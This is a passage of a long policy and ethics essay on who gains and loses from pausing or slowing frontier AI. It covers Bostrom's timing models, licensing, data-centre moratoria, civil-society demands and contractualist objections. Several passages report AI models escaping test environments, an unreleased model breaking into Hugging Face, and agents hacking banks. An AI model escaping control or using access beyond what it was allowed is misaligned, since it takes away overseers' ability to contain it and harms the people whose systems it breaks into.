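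- **By total lifespan.** In rich countries, people now around 80 will probably have the shortest lives in total, since the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. This favours an early launch. In poor countries high infant mortality complicates the picture, and Bostrom doesn't reach a conclusion.
- **By whether someone reaches about 70.** On this "full cup" view, years beyond 70 add little. The old have almost nothing to gain from a longer life, while the young could lose the normal lifespan they expect, so the best date would be much later.

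Bostrom rejects the full-cup view too. He thinks it seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even today, old people value their time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health.

Caring about other people doesn't change Bostrom's conclusion much. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. He expects these preferences to roughly cancel out, with a slight shift towards waiting if older people's wishes get extra weight.

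### Who would get the treatment?

In Bostrom's models, everyone who survives the launch gets the 1,400 years. He notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he leaves such questions out of the paper. These questions matter a great deal to the distributive objection, because a poor person who never got the treatment would still have faced the risk of the launch.

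As an illustration, take a poor woman with 30 years left, and let q be the chance that she gets the treatment after a successful launch. Launching raises her life expectancy if

(1 − p)(1,400q + 30(1 − q)) > 30

The table shows the highest risk at which this is true. The last column gives her best delay under Bostrom's method if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

| Her chance of treatment (q) | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best delay |
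|---|---|---|
| Certain | 98% | None |
| 1 in 10 | 82% | Under 2 months |
| 1 in 100 | 31% | About 9 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | About 28 years |

A one-in-ten chance of living 1,400 years gives her nearly as good a reason to hurry as certainty would, because a tenth of 1,400 years is still far more than she has left. If the chance were one in a hundred, she should want a long delay. Prioritarian weighting, by counting her interests more heavily, would then push the best date back, which is the opposite of the effect Bostrom describes.

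Late access weakens the argument less than no access does. If the treatment reached her country 20 years after everyone else, she would have about an even chance of living to see it, and the highest acceptable risk would still be about 96%. Amodei guesses that half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within ten years. If that held for this treatment, q would be well above one in ten.

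But all these figures are based on the assumption that superintelligence cures ageing. If the treatment gave her only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 6% at a one in ten chance of getting it, and less than 1% at a one in a hundred chance. So Bostrom's argument applies to the poor only if the benefit is enormous or they are very likely to receive it.

An average can hide all this. Suppose the richest fifth of people have 40 years left and are sure to get the treatment, while everyone else has 30 years left and a 1% chance of getting it. Launching would raise average life expectancy at any risk up to 90%, but the poorer four-fifths should refuse any risk above 31%. A LessWrong commenter gave a more extreme example, in which only the world's 3,000 billionaires would get the treatment. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours.

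Superintelligence could also harm poor people, not just fail to benefit them. cousin_it, another commenter, worries that powerful people might align superintelligence to themselves and keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. Bostrom's model leaves this danger out because it has no outcome worse than death. Other commenters doubted that the rich would have any reason to do this once machines could do all the work, and thought the rich might help the poor if it cost them almost nothing. Neither side had much evidence, but people with little power have more reason than others to worry about such servitude.

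### Future people, other cures and other wishes

Most of Bostrom's critics attack his starting point. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom leaves out future generations, although many people alive today care about them. On LessWrong, habryka argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, in which case humanity would probably have died out long ago.

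Bostrom replied that he sees the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated ethics, and thinks it is worth finding out what each part implies. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. Barnett defended the paper more strongly. He pointed to falling birth rates and weak action on climate change as signs that people care much more about those now living than about future people. He also cited a survey in which people, when asked plainly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Habryka answered that governments plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive stayed happy.

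Both can be right, since people may care about future generations without caring about them equally. But even a little concern can lengthen the best delay a lot. One commenter re-ran Bostrom's first waiting model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live another 1,008 years. None of the delays in the commenter's results was shorter than four years. Binder similarly found, in the earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

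Other critics think people could live much longer without superintelligence. One complained that Bostrom models many rates of safety progress but never estimates how likely ordinary medicine is to slow ageing within the next few decades. Barnett replied that Bostrom does model falling death rates. That is true, but Bostrom works out only how such a breakthrough would change the best date to build superintelligence, not how likely it is. If it were likely, many of the delays in his tables would be too short.

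quetzal_rainbow suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. It would offer a chance at a very long life without endangering anyone else. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or in medicine against ageing would make a longer wait worthwhile. He thought existing methods of preservation might already work, but noted that hardly anybody uses them. He had more hope that AI short of superintelligence could speed up research on ageing, which to him was another reason to put any pause as late as possible.

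Another objection is that people want more than years of healthy life. Jan Kulveit wrote that they also want their children to be happy, the world to continue, and to live in a world they understand. Häggström suspects that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom replied that although wanting one's children to live well favours waiting, wanting the same for one's parents favours hurrying. He also said that AI might help people understand the world better.

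This objection matters for the claim about disadvantaged people because Bostrom shows which date might give a poor or sick person the most good years, which isn't necessarily the date that person would choose. He accepts this in a footnote, with the example of an old person who would rather wait for the sake of a beloved grandchild.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom warns that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. Nobody can simply choose the date of superintelligence, and an attempt to change it may have other effects. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong:

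- The pause comes too early, people decide it was pointless, and they refuse a later one that would have helped.
- Badly designed rules add bureaucracy and slow useful applications without reducing the real dangers.
- Development continues in secret, or moves to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative states.
- An exemption for national security shifts AI work from civilians to the military.
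- Governments ignore calls for a pause, no catastrophe follows, and people stop listening to warnings.
- The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic importance, and countries compete harder.
- Countries agree to pause and then cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.
- A recession follows, people lose hope, and they fight over limited resources.
- The world spends longer exposed to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced.
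- Governments build a powerful apparatus to enforce the pause, and the world becomes more totalitarian.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps forward dangerously when the pause ends.
- Some activists become violent, and polarised debate makes careful policy impossible.
- AI companies close ranks and push safety researchers aside.
- A temporary pause turns into a permanent ban.

A commenter objected that many of these items describe a pause that fails. That is fair, but anyone deciding whether to campaign for a pause has to allow for failure. The items on useful applications and recession would probably hurt poor people most, because they have the least to fall back on. The last item could also affect people unequally because, as Bostrom notes in a footnote, the people who decide when to launch may never be very old or very sick. Each generation of them could then have good reasons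 to wait a few more decades, while others die.

Bostrom says that he is adopting the person-affecting view and leaving future generations for later work. Häggström sees this as an excuse that lets Bostrom publish a striking case for speed and then, when critics object, say that he was only exploring one point of view. Häggström fears that politicians and company leaders will take the case literally. Bostrom makes this easy for them by summing up his findings in a practical slogan straight after writing that they support no particular policy. But Bostrom's slogan includes a pause as well as speed, so anyone who quotes him in favour of launching without delay omits half of it.

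Bostrom prefers that the leading developer pause and use its lead over rivals to take extra precautions, since this needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He thinks a government moratorium could last too long or push the work towards the military, and a strict international ban could become permanent. He admits that leads are now only a few months, so a single company could not pause for long, but the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time.

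The pause Bostrom prefers would leave the leading developer as the only holder of a working AGI until the pause ended. During that time, the sick and the poor would be waiting for a technology that already existed, and the company would decide who could use it.

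## The case that a pause favours those already ahead

A pause could be unfair even if it took nothing away from anyone, because some people, companies and countries would start it with much better AI than others and might keep or widen that lead. Small AI companies, free-market writers and some socialists make versions of this objection.

Most of these arguments concern companies, and a gap between companies affects disadvantaged people only indirectly. If a start-up falls further behind OpenAI, a nurse in rural Kenya is no worse off unless prices rise, a free model disappears or nobody builds a tool in her language.

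### Models that only their makers can use

The gap is most obvious when companies keep their best models to themselves. Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to control them in tests. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions described a debate about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some employees want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

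Unreleased models are already useful to the companies that own them. If the companies kept improving their models but released nothing for a year, the gap between what they and the public could use would grow by a year's progress. It would grow faster if the internal models sped up the companies' research.

Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes another option, in which companies sell limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. Most buyers would probably be large firms and universities. Other people could still benefit from their work, since a patient can take a new drug without using the model that helped design it. But a village school that needed the model itself would get nothing.

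The usual safety case for a pause gives little support to this arrangement, because a model can do damage before its release. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. The first option in the AI Futures Project's plan is a compulsory, temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The group thinks the US government could require companies to pace development today with little preparation. Such a pause would stop the gap from growing, but companies could still use their existing internal models unless the rule also forbade that.

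The outside evaluators that Amodei proposes could find out whether companies obeyed the rules. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, asks in The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* (2026) how anyone would select them, and whether an industry-run body should make decisions that affect everyone. Evaluators also couldn't make access more equal. If the law lets a company use its best model privately, they can confirm that it does so, but they can't give anyone else access to the model.

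### Would rivals catch up?

David Bellamy said in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market in an industry-wide freeze. He works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates, and estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst of the Canadian company Cohere said a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most computing power, capital and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that smaller rivals would have to sell themselves to the leaders or close.

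Supporters of a pause can reply that it would bind the leaders first, because a ban on training models more capable than those that exist would still let a company six months behind train a model as good as the leaders'. Whether this reply works depends on the rule. The table uses Bellamy's six months and measures the gap in months of progress at today's pace, assuming that both companies would otherwise improve equally fast.

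| Rule | Gap after a year | When the follower reaches the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 6 months | After 6 months |
| Nobody may improve their models | 6 months | Not during the freeze |
| Nobody may go beyond today's best model | None | After 6 months |
| Everybody improves at half speed | 6 months | After 12 months |
| A limit rises at half speed from today's best model | None | After 6 months |

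Bellamy is right about a universal freeze, and partly right about a slowdown that applies equally to everybody. But the 2023 letter asked for a limit at the level of GPT-4, which would have let followers catch up. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wants common limits, which companies could exceed only as they came to understand how their models behave. Followers could catch up under that plan too, unless only the leaders could afford the research needed to exceed the limits.

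In *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) warns that a pause would take the lead away from companies defending themselves against hackers and eventually let attackers catch up. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a pause would freeze everyone's position. They could both be true if honest followers obeyed the rules and criminals didn't, but then the worry is about enforcement.

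The table makes the catch-up reply look stronger than it is in some ways. If regulators set the limit at the best public model, the leaders would keep whatever lead their internal models gave them. If regulators set it at the best internal model, they would have to find out how capable that model was. An agreement could also cap training below the scale the leaders had already reached and let them keep their existing models, so no follower could lawfully build an equal. Even if the leaders couldn't train better models, they would still have the most customers and the money to improve their products.

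Poor people, though, mainly need a good model to be cheap. Several companies with equally good models would have to compete on price, and if one of the models were open-weight, anyone with suitable computers could run it. A limit at the frontier could therefore help disadvantaged users even if the leading companies kept most of the market. Those users would get models as good as today's best but would still have to wait for anything better.

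### Licences, and the companies that ask for them

Regulation often favours large firms because much of its cost is fixed. Suppose testing, audits and lawyers for an AI licence cost $10 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on the licence, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half.

Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) makes this argument about America's state-by-state privacy laws, citing Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute in support. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's call for pacing, Huddleston's *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (2026) argued that there are better ways to balance the risks than shutting down innovation. Huddleston and DeHaven extend Cato's case about dominant firms to government in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, where they write that the greatest risk is less that government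 picks the wrong winners than "that it gets the power to pick them at all". If they are right, licensing would be dangerous even if honest officials ran it, because the companies with the most lobbyists would have the best chance of keeping their licences.

The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* compares the proposed pause to India's "License Raj", under which businesses long needed government permits to operate and expand. Big companies hired lawyers and made friends in government, so permits gave them an advantage over smaller competitors. According to the article, Sanders's pause would give big tech companies the same advantage in AI. The comparison fits the rules that would end his data-centre moratorium better than the moratorium itself, because those rules include federal approval of AI products before release. The civil-society moratorium would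 likewise end in independent certification.

Governments could reduce the problem by exempting weaker models, charging fees in proportion to revenue or paying for the tests themselves. The Daily Wire article itself accepts guardrails for the largest frontier models. Most small firms adapt existing models for particular uses and would need no licence with weaker models exempt. But a small firm that hoped to overtake the leaders would eventually need one.

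Amodei's critics think he wants such a system because it would suit Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares him to a drug company that helps write approval rules so expensive that no generic drug can reach the market. It lists restrictions on open-source AI as the first of three pillars of his plan. Perplexity, an AI search company, told NPR that people should be sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position. In a June essay, Amodei said Anthropic would put substantial money behind its own proposals for a law on testing frontier models and a policy on job losses. Ramos suspects an attempt to head off stricter regulation. She still welcomes a slowdown, but wants the government to call it because people would trust that more.

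Amodei's motives matter less than which parts of his plan would disadvantage Anthropic. The charge that the plan favours Anthropic is strong against restrictions on open-weight models, which would mostly hurt its competitors and would also hurt people who can't afford its products. The charge is much weaker against a limit on frontier progress, which would constrain Anthropic before almost anyone else.

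Anthropic has given up little so far by supporting a full pause. According to Lawfare, the company says a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier to take part. The condition is sensible, since a company that stopped alone would lose business to the others. It also means Anthropic can favour a pause in principle for years without having to stop.

### When computing power runs short

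A halt to data-centre construction could also reduce access to AI, because companies need data centres to serve their users as well as to train models. If demand keeps growing and supply doesn't, companies will have to raise prices, limit use or cut back free services. The New Republic's *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* warns that only large corporations might then be able to afford the technology.

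Even if prices rose by the same amount for everyone, poorer users would be hit harder. If a subscription went from $20 to $40 a month, someone earning $5,000 a month would spend 0.8% of their income on AI instead of 0.4%. For someone earning $200, the share would rise from 10% to 20%. Many people that poor use only free services, which companies could cut first because those services bring in little money. Shortages can affect better-off people too. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) describes himself as middle-class but keeps running out of tokens, the units in which companies measure use, and wondered whether to ask for more as a Christmas present.

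The academic Holly Buck made the left-wing version of this argument in Jacobin, a socialist magazine, in April 2026. She called a data-centre moratorium "a terrible idea" that raises serious concerns about equity, and warned the left to consider its effects on the rest of the world. According to the Democratic Socialists of America podcast episode *DSA v Data Centers*, she expects companies to build elsewhere, which would move the burden to other communities without reducing it.

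These two fears conflict, because computing power will become very scarce only if companies can't easily build elsewhere, and in that case other communities won't have to host the data centres. When only a few states impose a halt, companies can probably build elsewhere easily. Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* predicts that a few state bans would have no effect on AI, because a data centre in Texas can serve users as well as one in New York. However, Texas announced its own moratorium on 3 August, to last until regulators have audited the state's data centres. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) also predicts that projects will move, taking their investment and tax revenue with them.

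A national halt would probably cause a shortage. The New Republic article suggests Latin America as the next destination because it has cheap land and plentiful renewable electricity. But the Sanders bill would also forbid exports of AI chips to countries without similar laws, so American companies would find it much harder to move there.

Buck's opponents think she misunderstands what a moratorium is for. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), by Aaron Regunberg, calls a moratorium the only leverage people have to force democratic control of AI. In *The fight against AI datacenters isn't just about tech*, Taylor and Levin (2026) say that Buck's worry about denying poor people AI tools sounds much like an op-ed by two executives of Palantir, a surveillance company. They point out that the Sanders bill would lift the ban once Congress passes the laws the bill asks for,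 and they see no other way for people without money or connections to make the companies negotiate.

A moratorium might well give communities that power. But it works by making computing power scarce, and companies would pass some of the cost on to their users. Poor people would benefit overall only if Congress acted before prices rose much, or if the resulting laws were worth more to them than cheap AI. Palantir's executives agree with Buck, but their agreement isn't evidence of which outcome is more likely.

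A pause could affect wealth differently from access, because the rich would lose far more than others if AI shares fell. The New Republic's *The Big Greedy Data Center Next Door* notes that the richest tenth of American households own 87% of stocks. The average household in that tenth therefore owns about 60 times as much stock as the average household outside it. Noahpinion replies that a national ban would also put many Americans out of work, which would be harder on workers with few savings than a fall in share prices would be on investors.

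None of this applies to a pause in training. Companies use many of the same chips to train models and to run them, so a training pause would free up computing power for users and could make AI cheaper. They might prefer to use it for internal research, but they would have more reason to sell it if they couldn't train a better model.

### Armies and latecomers

Governments may also exempt themselves from a pause. Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that states have repeatedly taken control of powerful technologies, from missiles to supercomputers, for their own use. If a pause exempted military work, armies and intelligence agencies would get better models while clinics and schools waited. Companies with defence contracts would keep learning how to build those models. Countries without large military programmes would fall further behind, and people with little legal protection would have particular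 reason to fear better surveillance.

A pause needn't contain such an exemption. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, has proposed that the United States and China both stop training and releasing new models until they can ensure that AI will not escape human control. But governments will be reluctant to give up a military advantage unless they can check that their rivals have done the same. Amodei writes that an agreement with China must have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that cheating would not threaten a country's survival. Such a limited agreement would leave both governments with a good deal of military AI.

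Countries without frontier AI companies can also complain that an AI treaty would ask them to accept permanent dependence unless it gave them access to the technology. The writer Sebastian Mallaby wants an AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognised five countries as nuclear-armed and asked the others not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that four more countries have since acquired them. The treaty also offered countries without nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear technology. A similar bargain over AI could give poorer countries access to existing models and computing power in return for not building more dangerous models.

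Truthdig's *Is the AI Industry Reformable?* criticises the Sanders bill for ignoring this dependence, and argues that American companies dominate the world's digital economy so thoroughly that the relationship is colonial. The Free Beacon article objects instead that the bill would let other countries overtake American companies. Halting construction only in the United States would narrow its lead over any country that could build its own data centres and chips, but most poor countries can't build them.

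A restriction can also apply only to those behind. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, while American companies have been free to buy them. Suppose that the United States also stopped Chinese labs from renting such chips in data centres abroad, and that a lab six months behind the leaders could then improve only half as fast.

If the leaders kept up their pace, the six-month gap would grow to a year within twelve months. If the lab published its models' weights, the delay would also affect people far from China who use those models because they are cheap.

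A government could enforce a pause the same way it enforces export controls. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives anyone who wants to restrain it considerable leverage. The countries that control the supply chain hold most of that leverage and could easily use it to slow everyone else while sparing their own companies.

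### Which pauses would widen the gap?

The objection is strong against some proposals and weak against others:

| Kind of pause | Effect on the lead of those ahead |
|---|---|
| Keeping strong models internal | Grows for as long as training continues |
| National halt to data-centre building | Probably grows, as owners of existing data centres can charge more |
| Equal slowdown for every company | Stays the same, but followers take longer to reach today's best level |
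| Limit that binds only the most capable models, internal ones included | Shrinks, if followers can get chips and the military has no exemption |
| Moratorium on development, sale and use | Shrinks at first, as the leaders lose their main products |

The last row describes the civil-society proposal. Companies could hardly use it to keep a growing advantage to themselves, but it would close the gap by taking AI away from people who have it, without giving any to those who don't. Philosophers call this "levelling down", and many doubt that it makes anything better. The levelling would also be incomplete, because nobody can take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Those who own powerful computers could keep running such models after everyone else had lost access.

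The proposal's ban on financing could also undo some of the levelling. Google can pay its researchers from advertising revenue for years, whereas a start-up that depends on investors' money might close within months. Google could therefore have fewer competitors when the moratorium ended than when it began.

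## The case that a slowdown protects disadvantaged people

Many organisations that work with disadvantaged people want frontier AI to slow down or stop. The broadest such demand is the civil-society statement of 29 September 2026, whose signatories include groups working on racial justice, gender justice and labour rights. In the text published by Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom organisation, the signatories write that AI is already enabling mass fraud, speeding up surveillance and weapons, spreading misinformation, eliminating entry-level jobs, and concentrating power and wealth.

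The signatories think only binding rules will help. They regard the companies' new support for a slowdown as a significant admission, but complain that after each earlier warning the companies sped up again while governments talked. They refuse to let a few companies "determine what level of danger the public should accept", and note that makers of medicines and aircraft face much stricter rules.

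They therefore want governments to impose the ban and start negotiating a binding treaty, and they want investors to disclose what they already have at stake. Under the five conditions for lifting the moratorium, executives could face criminal charges over harms they failed to prevent, and governments would prohibit AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it.

The condition on critical sectors probably matters most to poor and sick people. It restricts the use of AI in fields such as health and finance, and it refers to AI generally, while most of the statement concerns frontier models. Strict controls could protect a borrower from a program that wrongly refuses her a loan, but they could also keep a symptom checker out of a village that has no doctor. A regulator would reject the symptom checker if she compared it with a good hospital, but might allow it if she compared it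 with what the villagers have now.

The signatories' list of harms does not single out any disadvantaged group. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression organisation, is more direct in a report on AI "red lines", or uses that governments should forbid outright. It says campaigners ask for bans partly because the risks very often fall disproportionately on historically marginalised groups. One example is technology that identifies migrants at borders from their faces or bodies.

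### The quarrel of 2023

In 2023, some of the best-known critics of AI's harms to marginalised people opposed the pause letter. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper that warned about the biases and environmental costs of large language models, was the first work the letter cited. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied to the letter in a joint statement.

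They wrote that the harms of AI come from what people and companies do with it now, and that talk of powerful digital minds distracts from those harms. They wanted rules that require transparency and accountability and prevent exploitative labour. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants under automated surveillance, gig workers, and workers traumatised by filtering AI output. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including labels for AI-generated media, but thought hype and fear overshadowed those proposals.

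According to Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Bender also said her concerns had always been the concentration of power, "reproducing systems of oppression", and damage to nature and to the supply of information. The philosopher Émile Torres complained that the letter ignored social justice and the harm OpenAI had already caused. Torres cited reports that Kenyan contractors earned poverty-level wages for reviewing graphic content to improve ChatGPT.

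Civil-society groups at the UK's AI Safety Summit that November took a similar position. AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation* lists software that influences workers' pay, systems that decide who gets social benefits, and biometrics in schools and migration. But not everyone concerned about vulnerable people opposed a pause. A group of doctors and public-health experts wanted a moratorium on AI research until governments regulated AI, despite its promise for medicine, as BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D* reports.

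By 2026 the two camps had moved closer. The September statement mentions the harms of existing AI and experts' warnings of an existential threat in the same paragraph. OpenAI and Anthropic had by then announced that their models had broken out of test environments, which made loss of control harder to dismiss. The two camps also did not need to agree on which danger was worse, since a moratorium would address both.

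### People with little to fall back on

People with savings and insurance can usually get through a bad year, but people without them may have to sell a sewing machine or take a child out of school, and may never recover what they lost. Poor people therefore have a reason to care about the speed of change as well as its direction.

Suppose a call centre employs 1,000 people, 30 of whom leave each year, and AI allows its owner to manage with 300 fewer. If the change takes ten years, the owner can stop replacing people who leave, and nobody has to lose a job. If it takes two years, only 60 people leave and the owner dismisses 240. A slowdown would do much less for young people seeking the entry-level jobs in the signatories' complaint, because the call centre stops hiring at either pace.

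Poor people should also be more careful about gambles they could survive but not easily recover from. Suppose fast AI progress would either raise or cut a household's income by 45%, and that food and rent cost $100 a month. A household on $200 a month has $100 to spare, which would become $190 or $10. A household on $2,000 with the same basic costs has $1,900 to spare, which would become $2,800 or $1,000. If each doubling of spare money is worth the same, the richer household should accept up to a 38% chance of the bad outcome, but the poorer one only up to 22%.

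This is compatible with Bostrom's argument that people with hard lives should want superintelligence sooner because they have less to lose. The two arguments concern different dangers. Savings can't help anyone if AI kills everybody, so Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on them, but they matter a great deal in a recession, mass layoffs or a long power cut. A poor person could reasonably want a cure for ageing soon and still fear the disruption on the way.

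Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warns that failures of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could bring essential services to a standstill, according to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*. A day labourer with no food at home would suffer within days if shops could not take payments. But the harm depends on people's reliance on digital systems as well as their poverty. A farmer who trades in cash might hardly notice a failure that seriously disrupted an office worker's week.

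The argument from reserves would also count against a pause that caused a recession or delayed a tool that would raise poor people's incomes. Supporters of a slowdown need to show that AI would cause larger or more sudden disruption than the slowdown would.

### Who agreed to the risk?

One Anthropic employee has publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, according to The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Savage Minds' *Anthropic’s IPO*, which objects that the public bears the risk of catastrophe "without ever having been asked". Everyone can object to this, but people who own no shares in AI companies, rarely use their products and cannot vote where those companies are based have more reason to.

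The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory of contractualism, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), makes the complaint more exact. On this theory, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one somebody could reasonably reject. We test a principle by comparing one person's objection with another's, so small benefits to millions of people can't add up to outweigh a terrible burden on one.

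Contractualists disagree about how to treat risks. *Ex ante* contractualists compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky, while *ex post* contractualists consider the full loss of those who turn out to be unlucky. Johann Frick defends the *ex ante* view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), partly with examples about vaccinating children. Suppose a vaccine will kill one child in a million but protects each child from a disease that would kill one in a thousand. On this view, nobody can reasonably reject the vaccine, because it improves every child's prospects, even though it will kill a few children.

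If we apply the *ex ante* test to superintelligence, a gain in average life expectancy is no longer enough to justify a launch. The poor woman discussed earlier has 30 years left and a one-in-a-hundred chance of receiving a treatment that would give her 1,400 years. If we read Amodei's 25% as the chance that everyone dies, she could expect about 33 years with a launch, slightly more than the 30 she could expect without one. If her chance of treatment were one in a thousand, she could expect only 23.5 years with a launch, and she could reasonably object however much other people stood to gain.

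The *ex post* version gives a less useful answer. A person whom AI kills and a person who dies waiting for a drug that AI would have produced both lose their lives. If we compare them one at a time, neither has the stronger objection, unless causing a death is worse than delaying a cure.

Another philosopher, Sven Ove Hansson, proposes that exposing people to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Road traffic arguably meets this standard. Drivers endanger one another, but most of them benefit from driving, and even people who don't drive eat food that lorries deliver. Frontier AI meets it less well. A farmer with no phone would die in a global catastrophe just as surely as an AI company's shareholders, but would get far less of the early benefit.

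On Hansson's standard, however, a slowdown is only one possible remedy. If the objection is that poor people bear the risk of AI without sharing in the benefits, a slowdown would help by reducing the risk. But companies and governments could also answer the objection by giving the farmer more of the gains, through cheap access to AI or a share of the profits. A slowdown is a better answer for people who would refuse the risk however much they were offered.

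No society could require everyone's consent to every risk, because one refusal would stop a railway. Patients haven't consented to a pause that might delay their treatment, either. Democracies usually deal with this by electing governments that can regulate risks on everyone's behalf. With AI, this works only for people in the few countries that host frontier companies. Kenyans, unlike Americans, can't vote for a Congress that would restrain OpenAI. Even some campaigners for a freeze overlook this difference. Phil Aroneanu, whose organisation is among the plaintiffs in the November lawsuit against the leading companies, wants a freeze until AI is under control and "the American people have a say", according to Common Dreams.

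People in other countries could at least receive compensation for harm. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in her country. But the Savage Minds essay argues that insurance and compensation funds assume someone can pay for the damage afterwards. Nobody could pay for a global catastrophe, so the essay calls for licences and tests beforehand. This is a good argument for prevention when the worst outcomes are possible, but it gives no particular reason to slow a model whose likely harms are ordinary, such as a hacked bank account.

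### Time for the law to catch up

Türk's open letter of 14 September 2026 is about governing AI before its dangers grow. A week earlier, he had complained to the UN's Human Rights Council that almost nothing limits the power a few men have over AI (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He wants companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, until research has made it safe, but he doesn't ask for a general pause. He welcomed Amodei's proposal for pacing, but called self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026).

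Most of the letter concerns what governments should do. Türk wants them to:

- require companies to assess and prevent harms to human rights;
- make companies report serious incidents, and give an independent body full access to investigate them;
- have qualified outsiders verify what AI agents can do;
- keep identifiable people responsible for agents' actions, without giving AI systems legal personality.

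Türk accepts that AI already benefits billions of people, for example by giving them information in their own languages and improving farming. But he warns that automating essential services can leave marginalised people further behind. If a computer wrongly stops someone's benefits, that person needs an official who can correct the mistake and a court that will hear an appeal. A richer person is less likely to depend on the benefits and can hire a lawyer. Institutions like these, and the time to build them, therefore matter more to people who can't protect themselves privately.

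Suppose a government needs four years to pass a law and staff a regulator, while companies release a new generation of AI models every six months. The regulator would start work eight generations late. If AI progressed at half the speed, it would start four generations late. A single six-month pause, which the 2023 letter requested, would reduce the delay only to seven generations. By this measure a lasting slowdown would help far more, especially in poor countries, where governments may need longer than four years.

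In a February interview with UN News (2026), Türk said that AI developers often exclude vulnerable groups and minorities. He also compared AI to medicines, which companies may test for a long time before selling. This comparison supports delaying release more clearly than stopping research, because drug companies can keep inventing medicines while they test earlier ones. Türk's proposal to restrict self-improvement would apply earlier, during development, since a dangerous model could escape before release.

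Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, doubts in *Slippery slop* that AI companies operate in a legal vacuum. She points out that laws on defective products, negligence and unfair business practices already apply to them. Several judges have let such cases against AI companies proceed past the first stage. Khan wants prosecutors to act immediately over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. The UN rights office takes a similar view of governments. Its June report, summarised in the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026), sets out duties that states already have at every stage of an AI system's life.

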